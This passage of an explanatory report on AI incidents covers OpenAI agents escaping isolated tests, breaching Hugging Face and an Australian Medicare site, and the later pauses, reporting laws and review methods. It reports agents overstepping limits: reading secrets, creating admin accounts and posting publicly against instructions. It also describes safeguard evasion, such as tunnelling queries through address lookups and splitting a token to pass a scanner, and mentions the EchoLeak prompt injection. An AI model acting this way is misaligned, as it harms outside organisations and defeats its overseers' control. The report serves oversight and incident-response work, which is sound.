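The repair may have accidentally made things worse, because rebuilding the service wiped the message board. Anyone who looked at the new version on 7 July would have found no notes. OpenAI had preserved the old storage, but someone would have needed a reason to read it.

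OpenAI published two accounts on the same day with different judgments of these failures. The technical report says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while the accompanying post says they "should have". The company was still reviewing its procedures then, and it has not explained who in the first team told whom.

Information from Hugging Face helped to solve the case, because each company had half of the evidence. Fortune's *OpenAI publishes technical report on how its agents hacked Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI first approached Hugging Face on 17 July as a possible victim. Three days later, OpenAI's staff found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored elsewhere. Hugging Face confirmed that it had already replaced two of these credentials after its own break-in, and that its investigation had turned up the name of an OpenAI server.

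### Five and a half hours on 19 July

OpenAI took its first steps to stop the tests five hours and 34 minutes after the alert on 19 July. In that time the agents did much of their damage to OpenAI itself. At 14:43 they read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and access keys. The Next Web's *OpenAI says earlier signals could have prevented the Hugging Face breach* points out that these included credentials for the monitoring tool that had raised the alert. By 16:00 the agents had full control of a machine underneath their test environment, and at 16:48 one of them created a new administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later.

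OpenAI also had more to shut down after it stopped the tests. By 23 July, it believed it had shut down all work involving the family of models mainly responsible. Two days later it stopped all training and use of the main model and its derivatives. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which had been little used. A large developer may have many copies and variants of a model running for different teams, and it can't stop the ones it doesn't know about. OpenAI is now building a tool that can find and halt tests across the company by type of work, agent or task.

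### The escape of 20 September

Two months later, OpenAI's monitors caught the September escape described earlier within 15 minutes, but engineers took more than two hours to stop it. On 20 September, a model in training had to identify the author of a blog post without live internet access. When its searches failed, it found a way to send questions to a public chatbot. According to Infobae's *Todos piden un botón para apagar la IA* (2026), the first outside reply arrived at 9:50, the monitoring system raised its highest alert 12 minutes later, and a reviewer saw the alert at 10:05. Engineers ended the run by hand at 12:34.

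Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security* also gives the figure of 15 minutes, which may count from the agent's first attempt. The starting point hardly matters, because most of the delay came afterwards. An automatic stop should have ended the run but failed. According to Infobae, OpenAI's report admits that this failure caused confusion over whether the run had to be stopped at all. Because there was no automatic stop, the reviewers may have thought the case was not serious enough to trigger one.

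The two incidents lost time in different places:

| Stage | July, from renewed internet access | 20 September, from the first outside reply |
|---|---|---|
| Until the alert | 11 days 12 hours | 12 minutes |
| From the alert until a person looked | Not published | 3 minutes |
| From then until engineers acted to stop it | 5 hours 34 minutes, including the wait for a person | 2 hours 29 minutes |
| Total | 11 days 17½ hours | 2 hours 44 minutes |
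| Share of the total after the alert | 2% | 93% |

OpenAI has not published how much of the last stretch went to understanding, deciding or halting in either case. The figures in the July column also depend on when the count begins. If it begins when the team noticed forbidden internet access in late May, detection was quick, but nearly eight weeks passed before someone who understood the problem stopped the tests.

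With the new monitoring, an escape like July's would have lasted under three hours at September's speed, far less than the 30 hours or more that the agents needed to breach Hugging Face. Nearly all the remaining delay was in the human response. Making the monitor twice as fast would have saved six minutes on 20 September, while a working automatic stop would have saved about two and a half hours.

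The delay did little damage this time. The agent asked the chatbot for the capital of France and then sent 18 more requests, and OpenAI rated the event much less serious than the earlier ones. Mediafax's *OpenAI suspendă activitățile de antrenare ale celor mai avansate modele AI* reports that OpenAI's investigation also found earlier cases in which agents had reached outside services by similar means, and that the monitoring system had not given all of them the expected severity. Some alerts had also been misread. When an agent did not obtain the information it was seeking, this was taken as a sign that its attempt to get out had failed, even though its requests had reached outside services. Faster alerts would not have helped in such cases, because the mistake was in how they were interpreted.

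### Work that developers stopped in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic both withdrew models or paused training in 2026 after something went wrong. The first recorded case that year involved an OpenAI model that was built to work alone for very long periods and had disproved a well-known mathematical conjecture. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes what happened when a limited group of staff began to use it.

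In one session, the model had instructions to post its results only to an internal chat, but the rules of the public contest it was working on called for a submission to a public website. The model spent an hour finding a gap in its restrictions, then posted to the website. OpenAI soon closed the submission, but other contestants had already seen the method and used it in their own entries. In another session, a security scanner blocked the model from using a password-like token, so the model got past the scanner by splitting the token in two and reassembling it later.

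OpenAI withdrew the model from internal use. It wrote new tests based on these failures, trained the model to remember instructions during long sessions, and added a monitor that follows a whole session and can pause it. In the replay test mentioned earlier, the new safeguards still missed some unwanted actions, all of which OpenAI rated low severity. In one, the model issued a command to kill every process it had permission to kill on its machine, and the command happened to time out. A low rating seems generous for that action, since only luck prevented harm. OpenAI restored limited access and had seen no serious evasion of the safeguards in the several weeks before it published the account.

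That account is dated 20 July, the day OpenAI linked its agents to the Hugging Face attack. So by then, one part of the company had already learned that very persistent models look for ways around their restrictions and had responded with closer monitoring and a pause, but the hacking tests ran without such monitoring.

OpenAI's next pause was much broader. Right after the Hugging Face incident, it stopped its most advanced models from working in research systems where they could run code or use tools with internet access. It then decided case by case what could resume. In August it announced that it had also paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Besides the incident, a second reason for pausing was that Astra might have critical cyberattack abilities. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that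 the company paused any internal activity that did not meet its stricter security requirements. A third reason, which Altman gave to the journalist Alex Heath (quoted by thezvi), was that unreleased models were showing "various degrees of misalignment".

In three incidents that Anthropic disclosed in July, its models broke into real companies' systems during security tests. Mills and Sabin (2026) report in *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* that the company afterward stopped outside hacking tests of unreleased models, briefly stopped its own tests, and shut down the riskier reinforcement learning environments for several weeks. It wanted time to introduce real-time monitoring and strengthen its isolated environments. Anthropic had earlier argued that it would have no immediate need to pause as long as it followed its safety rules.

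After the September escape, OpenAI paused all training, testing and tool use for its most capable models. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes this as the company's second pause in three months.

| Decision | Trigger | Length | Disclosed cost | Condition for resuming |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI withdraws its long-running model | Evasion of restrictions during internal use | Not published | None | New safeguards catch most replayed failures and miss only minor ones |
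| OpenAI's August pause | Hugging Face attack, Astra's abilities and signs of misalignment | Two weeks; the largest planned training run waited longer | "Great cost and delays", without figures; staff moved to safety work | Stronger isolation and monitoring for each job; for the largest run, evidence of alignment from smaller ones |
| Anthropic's pause | Three break-ins during tests | Several weeks; some training still paused at the end of August | About 150 product engineers moved to security, reliability and privacy; new product features paused | Manual review or better monitoring for each environment; security criteria for each team's return |
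| OpenAI's September pause | Escape of 20 September | No end date announced | The model involved does not return to training | Proof that the gap is closed, and further attempts to break out |

The conditions in the last column are stricter than the one OpenAI applied on 7 July, which required only that the known weakness be closed. The September condition, quoted in NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models*, also requires someone to search for further gaps before work resumes. OpenAI's safety case had assumed that the model could not reach the live internet and that monitoring would detect any attempt that succeeded. Once the first assumption failed, the argument for continuing no longer held, regardless of what the agent had asked the chatbot.

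According to *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions*, OpenAI also decided not to resume training the model that had escaped, although its scoring had correctly penalised the behaviour. Unlike a pause, this meant giving up the computing already spent on that run.

There is no public estimate of what the companies lost by making any of these decisions, so outsiders can't tell how much they were willing to give up for safety, or compare a two-week pause with the months of lead that a rival might gain. The two companies' pauses probably overlapped in August, which would have reduced the competitive disadvantage to both. They apparently hadn't arranged this, since Anthropic disclosed its pause only at the end of the month. Each company judged for itself when its conditions had been met.

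### Who can stop a run and who pays for it

Stopping a test is sure to inconvenience colleagues, while the harm from letting it run is uncertain and may fall on strangers. On 27 June, the on-call staff could have interrupted a test that other people at OpenAI were waiting for. If stopping it had proved unnecessary, everyone would have known who had wasted the time. Much of the later damage was to another company, Hugging Face.

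A developer should stop a run if the probability of serious harm multiplied by the size of the harm exceeds the cost of stopping. Suppose an alert has a 1% chance of being the start of a $5 million disaster, and ending the run would waste $20,000 of work. The expected harm is $50,000, so the developer should stop. But if the developer expects to bear only a fifth of the harm, its own expected loss from continuing is $10,000, which is less than the $20,000 it would lose by stopping. An engineer who will be held responsible for the wasted $20,000, and will probably never hear of the disaster, has even less reason to stop.

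If engineers can save the state of a run and continue it later, a two-hour pause costs only the idle chip time. If that comes to $2,000, say, pausing becomes the better choice even for a developer that counts only its own losses. Staff should therefore be able to pause a run while they are still finding out what an alert means, without having to end it.

Lawmakers can also make it more expensive for companies to keep running a system after a warning. Julie Menin, who leads New York's city council, has proposed requiring an off switch in every AI system sold in the city, with fines of $25,000 per case. Infobae reports that the fine would apply to each agent in a group, so a hundred agents could cost a company $2.5 million. But the bill covers systems that companies sell, and the model mainly responsible for the Hugging Face attack was for internal research only. OpenAI also had an off switch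 on 20 September, but the switch was unreliable and the company was slow to decide to use it.

The people who can stop work need not be the same people who can restart it. A developer can let many people order a pause, including an on-call engineer at night, because a mistaken pause is easy to correct. A mistaken restart can repeat the incident, as the one on 7 July did, so restarting deserves a slower decision by people who have heard from every team involved. OpenAI says in its plan that it will define who has authority to pause work and to approve its return, but it does not say who that will be.

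### Making a stop the default

In August, OpenAI introduced a rule for its most serious alerts, which concern likely violations of a critical security boundary. OpenAI expects the teams it pages to pause the activity unless they can conclusively show within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

The rule would have changed the decision of 27 June if that alert had counted as serious enough. The on-call staff looked for a reason to stop and found none convincing. Under the new rule, they would have needed proof that the alert was false to continue, and their investigation had just shown that it was real. On 19 July, the rule would have stopped the tests when the deadline passed at 12:33, more than two hours before the agents read the 956 secrets. This assumes that the security tool's alert would have triggered the rule and that engineers could have halted the tests at once.

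The rule did not work as intended on 20 September, a month after OpenAI announced it. If the teams received the page together with the alert at 10:02, they should have paused the run by 10:32. The run continued for another two hours. Expecting people to pause a run is less reliable than having a mechanism that pauses it, because people under pressure can keep discussing a case past the deadline without ever deciding to break the rule.

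OpenAI is working on a system that ends a test automatically if the people it pages do not respond within a short time. It would not have helped on 20 September, when someone responded within three minutes and the hesitation came afterwards. A timer would cover both missed pages and hesitation if it stopped the run after 30 minutes unless a named person had recorded why the alert was false. John Kennedy, a US senator who has proposed an off-switch law, compares his idea to a jet-ski rider's wrist cord, which automatically cuts the engine if the rider falls off.

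Automatic stops need testing too, because otherwise a developer may discover that one is broken only during an emergency. Engineers can regularly trigger the stop on a harmless run and time how long the run takes to end. They also need a second, independent way to halt the run, with instructions to use it immediately if the first fails. Such an instruction might have prevented the confusion on 20 September.

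### What happens when stops are often false

One objection to default stops is that they will interrupt a lot of harmless work. Researchers who lose an afternoon to a false alarm every week will press for exceptions, and the staff on duty will learn to dismiss alerts so that work can go on, so the rule would no longer be enforced.

Whether this happens depends mainly on the number of false alerts. In the earlier example of ten million sessions a month, a single layer of monitoring produced about 10,000 false alerts. If staff could clear 80% of them within 30 minutes, the rule would still cause 2,000 needless stops a month, more than 60 a day. No company would put up with that for long, so the objection is correct for this kind of monitor.

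With a second layer, the same example produced 81 real alerts and 100 false ones. If staff again cleared 80% of the false ones in time, the rule would cause 81 justified stops a month and 20 needless ones. People who see that four out of five stops were justified have a good reason to keep the rule. OpenAI also applies its rule only to the most severe alerts, which should be fewer still. Its monitor for internal coding agents raised about seven alerts of moderate severity a day. Even if all of those were false and the rule applied to every one, clearing 80% in time would leave one or two needless stops a day across the company.

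Restricting the rule to severe alerts risks missing serious cases that are rated too low. Some of the earlier escapes that OpenAI found in September had been rated too low, so the rule would never have applied to them. A developer that narrows the top category to reduce the burden on its researchers may exclude the next serious case, and it will receive fewer complaints that could alert it to the mistake.

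False stops also do less damage when they are short. The monitor for OpenAI's long-running model pauses a session and alerts the user, who can look at what happened and let the model continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI made the first version deliberately cautious, then adjusted it to cut unnecessary interruptions, and says this did not weaken the safeguards. This order seems sensible, because engineers can learn from the early false stops what to adjust. But the user who judges the alarm also wants the work finished. That may be acceptable when a model has opened the wrong file, but if it has reached the internet, someone with no stake in the task should decide.

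Fatigue would probably first affect how staff judge alerts. Tired staff can comply with the 30-minute rule by declaring alerts false after a glance, and the number of stops would fall just as it would if the monitor had improved. A developer can make this harder by requiring a written reason for each dismissal that someone else can check. If the alert was about a possible escape, the reason should state whether any request left the isolated environment, which the checker can confirm from network records. It doesn't matter whether the agent found what it was looking for. A second person could also recheck a few dismissed alerts each week. If many of the dismissals turned out to be wrong, the developer would know that its staff had stopped taking the rule seriously.

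## How failures are defined, recorded and reported

Staff can recheck a dismissed alert only if someone kept a record of it. Similarly, reviewers can later study only the failures that someone noticed, recognised as failures and wrote down. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI and outside experts reviewed months of logs to reconstruct what OpenAI's agents had done earlier in the year, according to CTech.

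The definition of a failure determines which failures people record. Suppose the online shop records a wrong refund promise only when a customer disputes the charge. If 100 customers receive a wrong promise and 30 dispute the charge, the reviewers will study those 30 cases and never learn of the other 70.

### What counts as an incident

The AI Incident Database, a public catalogue, uses one of the broadest definitions. It includes any alleged harm or near harm to people, property or the environment in which an AI system played a part, even without proof that the AI was at fault.

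The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an international body of mostly rich countries, counts an event as an AI incident only if it has led to harm. The harm can be injury, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of human rights or of laws that protect basic rights, or damage to property, communities or the environment. If an event could plausibly lead to such harm but has not, the OECD calls it a hazard.

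The European Union's AI Act has a narrower category, the "serious incident". This means a death or serious harm to someone's health, a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law on fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment.

California's SB 53, a law on the most powerful AI models, defines a "critical safety incident" as any of the following:

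- death or injury after someone gains unauthorised access to a model's weights;
- death or injury because the developer has lost control of a model;
- harm from a catastrophic risk, meaning one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or do over $1 billion of damage;
- a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher catastrophic risk.

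Only the last of these can apply when nobody has suffered any harm.

On 20 September 2026, OpenAI's agent escaped and reached a public chatbot without doing any harm. According to Tom's Hardware, it got past the network filters by sending its queries through the service that looks up internet addresses. The definitions differ on how to classify this near miss.

| Definition | Does the escape count? | Reason |
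|---|---|---|
| AI Incident Database | Probably | Near harm is enough |
| OECD incident | No | No harm followed, though it could be a hazard |
| EU serious incident | No | No serious harm followed |
| California critical safety incident | Probably not | It would have to involve deception and show a higher catastrophic risk |

A lawyer could argue that sneaking queries past a filter is deceptive. It is harder to argue that asking a chatbot for the capital of France shows a higher risk of catastrophe, although the ability to get past the filter might show one. Even the Hugging Face attack is a borderline case under California law, because it injured nobody and did far less than $1 billion of damage.

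In another case that didn't fit neatly into one category, OpenAI's agents wrote about 18,000 posts on a dormant German-language wiki. The Next Web's *OpenAI confirms the wiki incident and promises a disclosure framework within weeks* reports that the company handled this as a research finding about misalignment, whereas it treated the Hugging Face attack as a security incident. Security teams have long made a habit of telling the people affected, while researchers who find odd behaviour in a model usually save it for a paper.

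### Who has to report, and how soon

| Rule | Who reports | Deadline | Applies from |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Providers of AI for uses such as hiring or medical devices | 2 days for disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious incidents | 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the system |
| EU code of practice, general-purpose models | Developers that have signed it | 5 days for a serious cybersecurity breach, 15 for serious harm | August 2025 |
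| California SB 53 | Developers of frontier models | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Large developers of frontier models | 72 hours | 1 January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Developers of frontier models | 72 hours, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | Probably 1 January 2028 |

As of December 2026, only California's law and the EU's rules for general-purpose models apply. An amendment of July 2026 postponed the EU's requirements for high-risk systems, so the 2-, 10- and 15-day deadlines will have little practical effect until those requirements apply. The AI Act separately requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay, and the code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, gives deadlines for these reports.

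The American laws cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, which only a few companies can afford. New York and Illinois adopted California's definition of a critical safety incident. Sidhu and colleagues note that an earlier version of New York's law would have set a threshold of 100 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion in damage.

The starting date for incident reports in Illinois is uncertain. National Law Review's *Client Alert- Illinois Raises the Bar for Frontier AI Governance* gives 1 January 2028, but the law's reporting section contains no date. MS Law Group (2026) expected the law to take effect a year earlier and most of its practical requirements to follow by 2028.

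Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, the 72-hour reporting period begins when a developer has enough facts to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. The developer can file a short report and amend it later. Large developers that fail to report face penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for later ones.

The first report needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies and a short, plain description. That is enough to alert an official but not to establish a cause. Other developers will learn even less, because the reports are exempt from freedom-of-information requests. The state will publish anonymised totals once a year from 2029. Reports under the EU code also go to the authorities and are not made public.

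All these deadlines depend on the developer knowing that something happened. A company that rarely searches its logs will have fewer incidents to report.

### Eighty-four days in Australia

On 18 June 2026, an internal OpenAI agent without the usual safeguards broke into a statistics website of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. Its task was to research medical spending. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents released in the Australian parliament, describes how the agent used a public page to run instructions on the server without a password. The agent read program files and settings and created a small test file. OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen patients' records.

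OpenAI emailed Services Australia, the agency that runs the site, on 10 September, 84 days after the breach. It had discovered the breach on 11 August, according to TechRadar's *'This situation is obviously unacceptable'*, so it took 54 days to detect it and another 30 to notify the agency. ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reports that the company attributed the second delay to "validating and investigating the facts".

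OpenAI's email went to a public mailbox for security tips. Tom's Hardware's *Australia says OpenAI took 84 days to email* adds that staff checked the mailbox only once a day and that it attracted hoaxes. They saw the email a day and a half after it arrived and confirmed the weakness on 15 September. The prime minister's office heard about it nine days after the email.

For those 84 days, the agency had no warning of a weakness that anyone else could have found. If the chance of someone exploiting it were 1% a week, the risk over the whole period would be about 11%. Investigators also had to start with evidence that was almost three months old. The agent may have affected systems at three other public bodies, which could have begun checking their records much sooner.

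Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) reports that the Australian government did not itself notice the break-in, and that Prime Minister Anthony Albanese said investigators would look into why.

A 72-hour limit would have saved 27 of the 84 days. Only better monitoring could have shortened the first 54. But New York's and Illinois's rules would probably not have covered this breach even if they had been in force, since it injured nobody and the agent targeted a website, not its developer's controls. The rules also require reports to state authorities, whereas the website's owner most needed to know about this breach.

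A legal duty to report failures doesn't guarantee fast reporting either. Services Australia must notify a regulator of serious data breaches. iTnews' *Services Australia may get powers to rein in data breach exposure* reports that auditors examined 165 notifications the agency made over seven years, and that 71% came at least 50 days after it learned of the breach.

Six days after its email, OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment*, a voluntary policy for disclosing unexpected behaviour. The Tribune's *OpenAI flags six instances of misaligned behaviour of AI models* reports that OpenAI admitted its earlier disclosures had been "ad hoc and less frequent than ideal". Any employee can now flag a case. According to Gulf News' *OpenAI launches framework to report unexpected AI model behaviour*, OpenAI aims to publish simple cases within six business days and those needing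 a minor investigation within 12, but has set no timetable for complex ones.

OpenAI puts cases that affect outsiders on the track without a timetable, although it intends to publish an initial notice as soon as possible. The details could help attackers while the weakness is still open, which is a good reason to wait before publishing them. But a developer can privately warn the system's owner on the day it finds the breach.

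### What public databases can measure

The public record of AI failures depends heavily on journalists. The AI Incident Database accepts submissions from anyone, and editors check them, usually against news reports. Its numbering had reached 1253 by the end of October 2025 (Atherton, 2025, *AI Incident Roundup*) and passed 1780 in 2026.

The OECD's monitor collects news articles automatically and uses AI to summarise and label them. In late November 2026, it listed about 19,300 incidents and hazards, which vary widely in seriousness. *Simultaneous Outages Hit Major AI Chatbots Globally* (OECD, 2026) records a temporary loss of service as an incident. *AI Cybersecurity Models Raise Global Security Concerns* (OECD, 2026) covers the release of two models that governments worried could be misused, although no harm had occurred.

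One entry can also cover many failures. AI Incident Database's *Supply chains* records 19 unauthorised actions by agents during tests at the UK's AISI as a single incident. But the database numbered four manipulated videos of Croatian public figures separately. One of those videos dated from 2023 but entered the database in 2026, so a rise in new entries does not necessarily mean a rise in recent failures.

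The number of entries depends on three things:

entries = number of uses × failure rate × share of failures that reach the database

Suppose people use AI systems for a billion tasks in a year, and one task in a million ends in a serious failure. That makes 1,000 failures, and if 5% of them reach a database, the database gains 50 entries. The next year, people use the systems twice as much, the failure rate halves, and journalists become more interested, so 10% of failures reach the database. It gains 100 entries, twice as many as the year before, even though the systems have become safer.

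The OECD's figures on AI incidents in the news don't show whether AI systems failed more often. Its count rose almost 50% between April and October 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Tracking Corporate AI Threats Via Federal Database Gains Support* (2025), but the OECD also notes that incidents have declined as a share of all AI news.

Aviation has better numbers than AI because governments collect accident reports and know how far aircraft fly. Researchers have also estimated how many aviation events go unreported, and nobody has a comparable figure for AI. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, cite a study that found about 91% of collisions between wildlife and commercial aircraft reached the US aviation regulator's systems.

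A developer can calculate a failure rate for its own tests. Anthropic searched 141,006 runs in which its models had internet access and found the three break-ins that led to its pause, a rate of about one in 47,000 runs. With only three cases, the underlying rate could plausibly be between one in 16,000 and one in 230,000. The rate also applies only to those tests, and ordinary customers give models very different tasks.

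### Why a developer might keep quiet

Developers know far more about their failures than journalists do, but a written account can be used against them in court. In *Notes for the Growing AI Safety Ecosystem* (McGregor, 2026), the founder of the AI Incident Database explains that people suing for damages must prove harm, and that a company may have to hand over its internal records. Plaintiffs' lawyers therefore want honest descriptions of what went wrong. The legal risk grew in March 2026, when a jury found Meta and Google liable in a trial over social media addiction while about 2,000 similar lawsuits were pending.

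Caroline Jeanmarie of the Future Society, a non-profit that works on AI governance, told Bloomberg Government that reporting incidents can reduce a company's legal risk. A company in court has to show that it acted reasonably, and a record of learning from incidents helps it do so. A report probably helps only if the company then fixed the problem, because a report that everyone ignored is worse for its defence than no report.

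McGregor advises companies to have their lawyers turn incidents into engineering requirements without increasing their liability. Engineers could then fix the fault, but other developers would learn little if the lawyers removed the account of how the incident happened.

Fear of bad publicity discourages companies from monitoring closely and from publishing what they find. Reuters, cited by The Next Web, reported that OpenAI's leaders had known about the wiki episode for weeks but kept it hidden while they dealt with the Hugging Face attack. A spokesperson said the legal team had not discouraged an investigation.

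Reporting also takes work, and most of the benefit goes to competitors. Suppose five developers each find one fault a year that the others' systems share. Publishing a report costs the developer $200,000 in staff time and bad publicity, and saves each of the other four $100,000. If all five publish, each loses $200,000 and saves $400,000. But a developer that doesn't publish while the others do saves $400,000 and loses nothing, so each has a reason to let the others do the reporting.

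### Confidential and compulsory reports

Pilots in the US have a personal reason to report their mistakes, because doing so can protect them from penalties. NASA runs a confidential reporting system for aviation close calls on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), the US aviation regulator. NASA cannot punish the people who report, and it removes identifying details before sharing the reports. The FAA also generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reports it within ten days, unless it involved an accident or a crime.

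*Message Incoming* (Croxton, Robusto and colleagues, 2024), published by the Federation of American Scientists, proposes a similar system for AI. The system would be based at the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a US agency that sets standards but does not enforce them, and would cost an estimated $10–25 million a year. Contributors could stay anonymous to everyone except the system's staff. They might also see other companies' reports earlier or in more detail, which would make it less attractive to learn from those reports without contributing any.

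The aviation model won't transfer completely to AI. A developer may most fear a lawsuit from a customer, which a regulator can't promise to prevent. Lawmakers would have to decide how far courts may use the failure reports, and strict limits could make it harder for victims to learn what happened to them.

Voluntary systems also tend to miss the cases that companies most want to hide. A compulsory system puts honest companies at less of a disadvantage, because their rivals have to report too. But Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours limited regulation, warned in Bloomberg Government's article that sweeping requirements could burden developers and produce little useful information. He would limit reporting to critical incidents involving specific abilities.

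Wei and Heim studied reporting in nine safety-critical industries and found that a single system rarely serves both learning and accountability well. People are less likely to voluntarily report a mistake if they expect a fine, so the two goals may need separate systems. Wei and Heim also recommend collecting reports from different groups, since each sees different things. The FAA, for example, has at least eight voluntary programmes for different kinds of aviation workers.

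The Future Society would make reporting compulsory for deaths, disruption of critical infrastructure and threats involving weapons of mass destruction, and voluntary for near misses and operational failures. Dixon and Frase of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, propose that all compulsory reports cover the type of event, the harm and its severity, technical data, those affected and the circumstances. Sidhu and colleagues include near misses in their definition of an incident. If compulsory and voluntary reports shared a format, investigators could compare a near miss at one company with an accident at another.

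A mixed system seems the most promising, because mandatory reporting works best for a small number of severe events that are easy to recognise. It would still depend on developers judging severity correctly, and OpenAI had rated some of its earlier escapes too low. McGregor suggests that governments start with security incidents, for which they already have procedures. This would be easier politically, but it could leave out failures like the posts on the German wiki.

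### Tens of thousands of episodes

Better reporting will not help much if nobody has time to read the reports. In September, Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*, an Axios article, that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of episodes of model behavior that outside evaluators would consider problematic. Models had escaped isolated environments, hijacked websites, written their own instructions and tried to avoid monitoring. The total included failed attempts, and most episodes were not known to have caused real-world harm.

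The number is large partly because companies run hundreds of thousands of tests or more, some of them designed to provoke misbehaviour. If 5% of 600,000 runs contain something problematic, that makes 30,000 episodes. The total also depends on how people count episodes, as it does with the databases. For example, a hundred agents using one forbidden message board could count as one episode or a hundred.

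Spending 15 minutes on each of 30,000 episodes would take five people about a year. If a full review takes three people two weeks, fully reviewing all 30,000 would keep around 3,600 people busy for a year. A team of 20 could complete about 170 full reviews in a year, or one for every 180 episodes.

If reviewers chose only the most harmful episodes, they would leave out most near misses, including those where only luck prevented damage. They could first group episodes with the same apparent cause and study one or two from each group in depth. They could then give priority to new kinds of behaviour and to episodes where a safeguard failed, even if no harm followed.

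They should also check a random sample of the rest. Suppose they look closely at 300 of the 30,000 episodes and find that staff underrated six. Then about 600 episodes in the whole backlog are probably more serious than their ratings suggest, with a plausible range of roughly 200 to 1,300. A company that studies only the episodes already marked as serious could not discover this.

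## How organisations review their own failures

Once an organisation has chosen an episode to study, it has to find out what happened and why, and then change something. Most reviews take place inside the organisation that failed, because it holds the records and employs the people who made the decisions.

### From records to repairs

To review the online shop's refund fault, the team first preserves the records, because a rollback can overwrite the faulty version and routine deletion can remove the conversations. On Monday, someone copies the logs, the faulty chatbot and its instructions. This should take minutes, so that it doesn't delay the rollback.

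The reviewers then build a timeline. They note who knew what at each point, and use timestamps where they can because people often misremember the order of events. The shop released the update on Thursday, and the chatbot made its first wrong promise two hours later. Nobody noticed until Monday, so most of the harm came from slow detection.

Next, the reviewers separate the trigger, which set off the failure, from causes that already existed. The trigger was the instruction to give shorter answers. But the chatbot was already allowed to reword the refund terms, and none of the 200 saved questions concerned an old purchase. If the shop only restores longer answers, its next change of style could cause the same failure. For each suspected cause, the reviewers can ask whether the failure would have happened, or done as much harm, without it.

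They also ask why each safeguard failed. The shop may have had no safeguard at that point, one that checked for something else, or one whose alert somebody dismissed. In this case, the saved questions ran as planned but covered the wrong purchases, so the shop needs new ones. New questions would not help if a monitor had flagged the first wrong promise and a tired employee had closed the alert.

Every change needs a named owner and a deadline. A colleague can easily check whether Maria added ten questions about old purchases by Wednesday, but nobody can tell when "improve testing" is finished. Someone also has to check that the new questions work, by running the shop's saved copy of the faulty chatbot through all 210 questions. If the chatbot passes, the new questions have failed to catch the fault.

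### Reviews without blame

In a blameless review, reviewers assume that people acted sensibly given what they knew, and nobody faces punishment for an honest mistake. The main purpose is to get accurate information from the people closest to the failure.

Suppose the employee who planned the shop's update was meant to read 20 conversations on Friday, but skipped them because a manager wanted another job finished. If she expects punishment, she may say she read them and saw nothing wrong. The reviewers might then raise the number to 50, which the next busy employee will also skip. If she can safely tell the truth, the reviewers learn that the team skips the check whenever it is busy.

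Blame can also end an inquiry too early. Reviewers who have found a culprit may stop looking for other causes, but if the company replaces that person, the successor will work with the same tools and deadlines.

Critics object that blameless review lets those responsible escape consequences. The objection is strongest for people in charge, because a manager who cut testing time can blame "the process". People harmed by the failure may also want more than a list of improvements. *AI Morbidity and Mortality* (Mui, Sittig and colleagues, 2026) proposes that hospitals hold reviews that are "blame-free but not accountability-free". Reviewers would assign changes to people at the right level without deciding who deserves punishment.

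This answer works for honest mistakes, but not for someone who knowingly broke a rule or falsified a log. An organisation can handle such cases through a separate disciplinary process that gathers its own evidence, so that witnesses in the review can still speak freely. Reviewers can also record a manager's decision as a cause without judging the manager. For example, a board needs to know if the company brought a launch forward and cut testing to three days.

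The case for blameless review rests largely on this reasoning about incentives. Mui and colleagues borrow the practice from surgery but have not tested whether it reveals more facts about AI failures.

### Why an agent failed

An agent works through many steps and tools, so its failures can start in more places than a chatbot's. Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025), in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, sort the causes into three groups:

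- System factors stay the same from one use to the next. They include training data, feedback, learning methods, the system prompt and the scaffolding, which is the code that connects the model to its tools and users. The causes of the sycophantic GPT-4o update belong here.
- Contextual factors belong to a particular use, such as a vague task, a tool with more access than the task needs, or a web page containing malicious instructions.
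- Cognitive errors are faults in how the agent handled the task. It may fail to notice something, misunderstand it, choose badly or carry out a good choice incorrectly. The label describes observable behaviour and does not assume that an agent thinks like a person.

System and contextual factors make cognitive errors more likely, and those errors lead directly to the incident. Ezell and colleagues illustrate the errors with an agent that adds payments to a website. It might overlook an existing part of the program and build a duplicate, or not understand that a subscription means charging customers repeatedly. It might write its own form for card details when a safer one was available, or leave out the code for handling errors. Customers might report any of these as "payments don't work", but the developer would need to know which error the agent had made.

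Ezell and colleagues apply the framework to EchoLeak, a weakness in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that can read a user's email. Researchers showed that an attacker could make Copilot reveal confidential data by emailing the user hidden instructions, without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the weakness after the researchers reported it.

| Group | Known from public information | Still unknown | Records needed |
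|---|---|---|---|
| System | The scaffolding did not stop the malicious instructions or the release of confidential data | How the defences worked, and whether the repair is adequate | System documentation and change logs |
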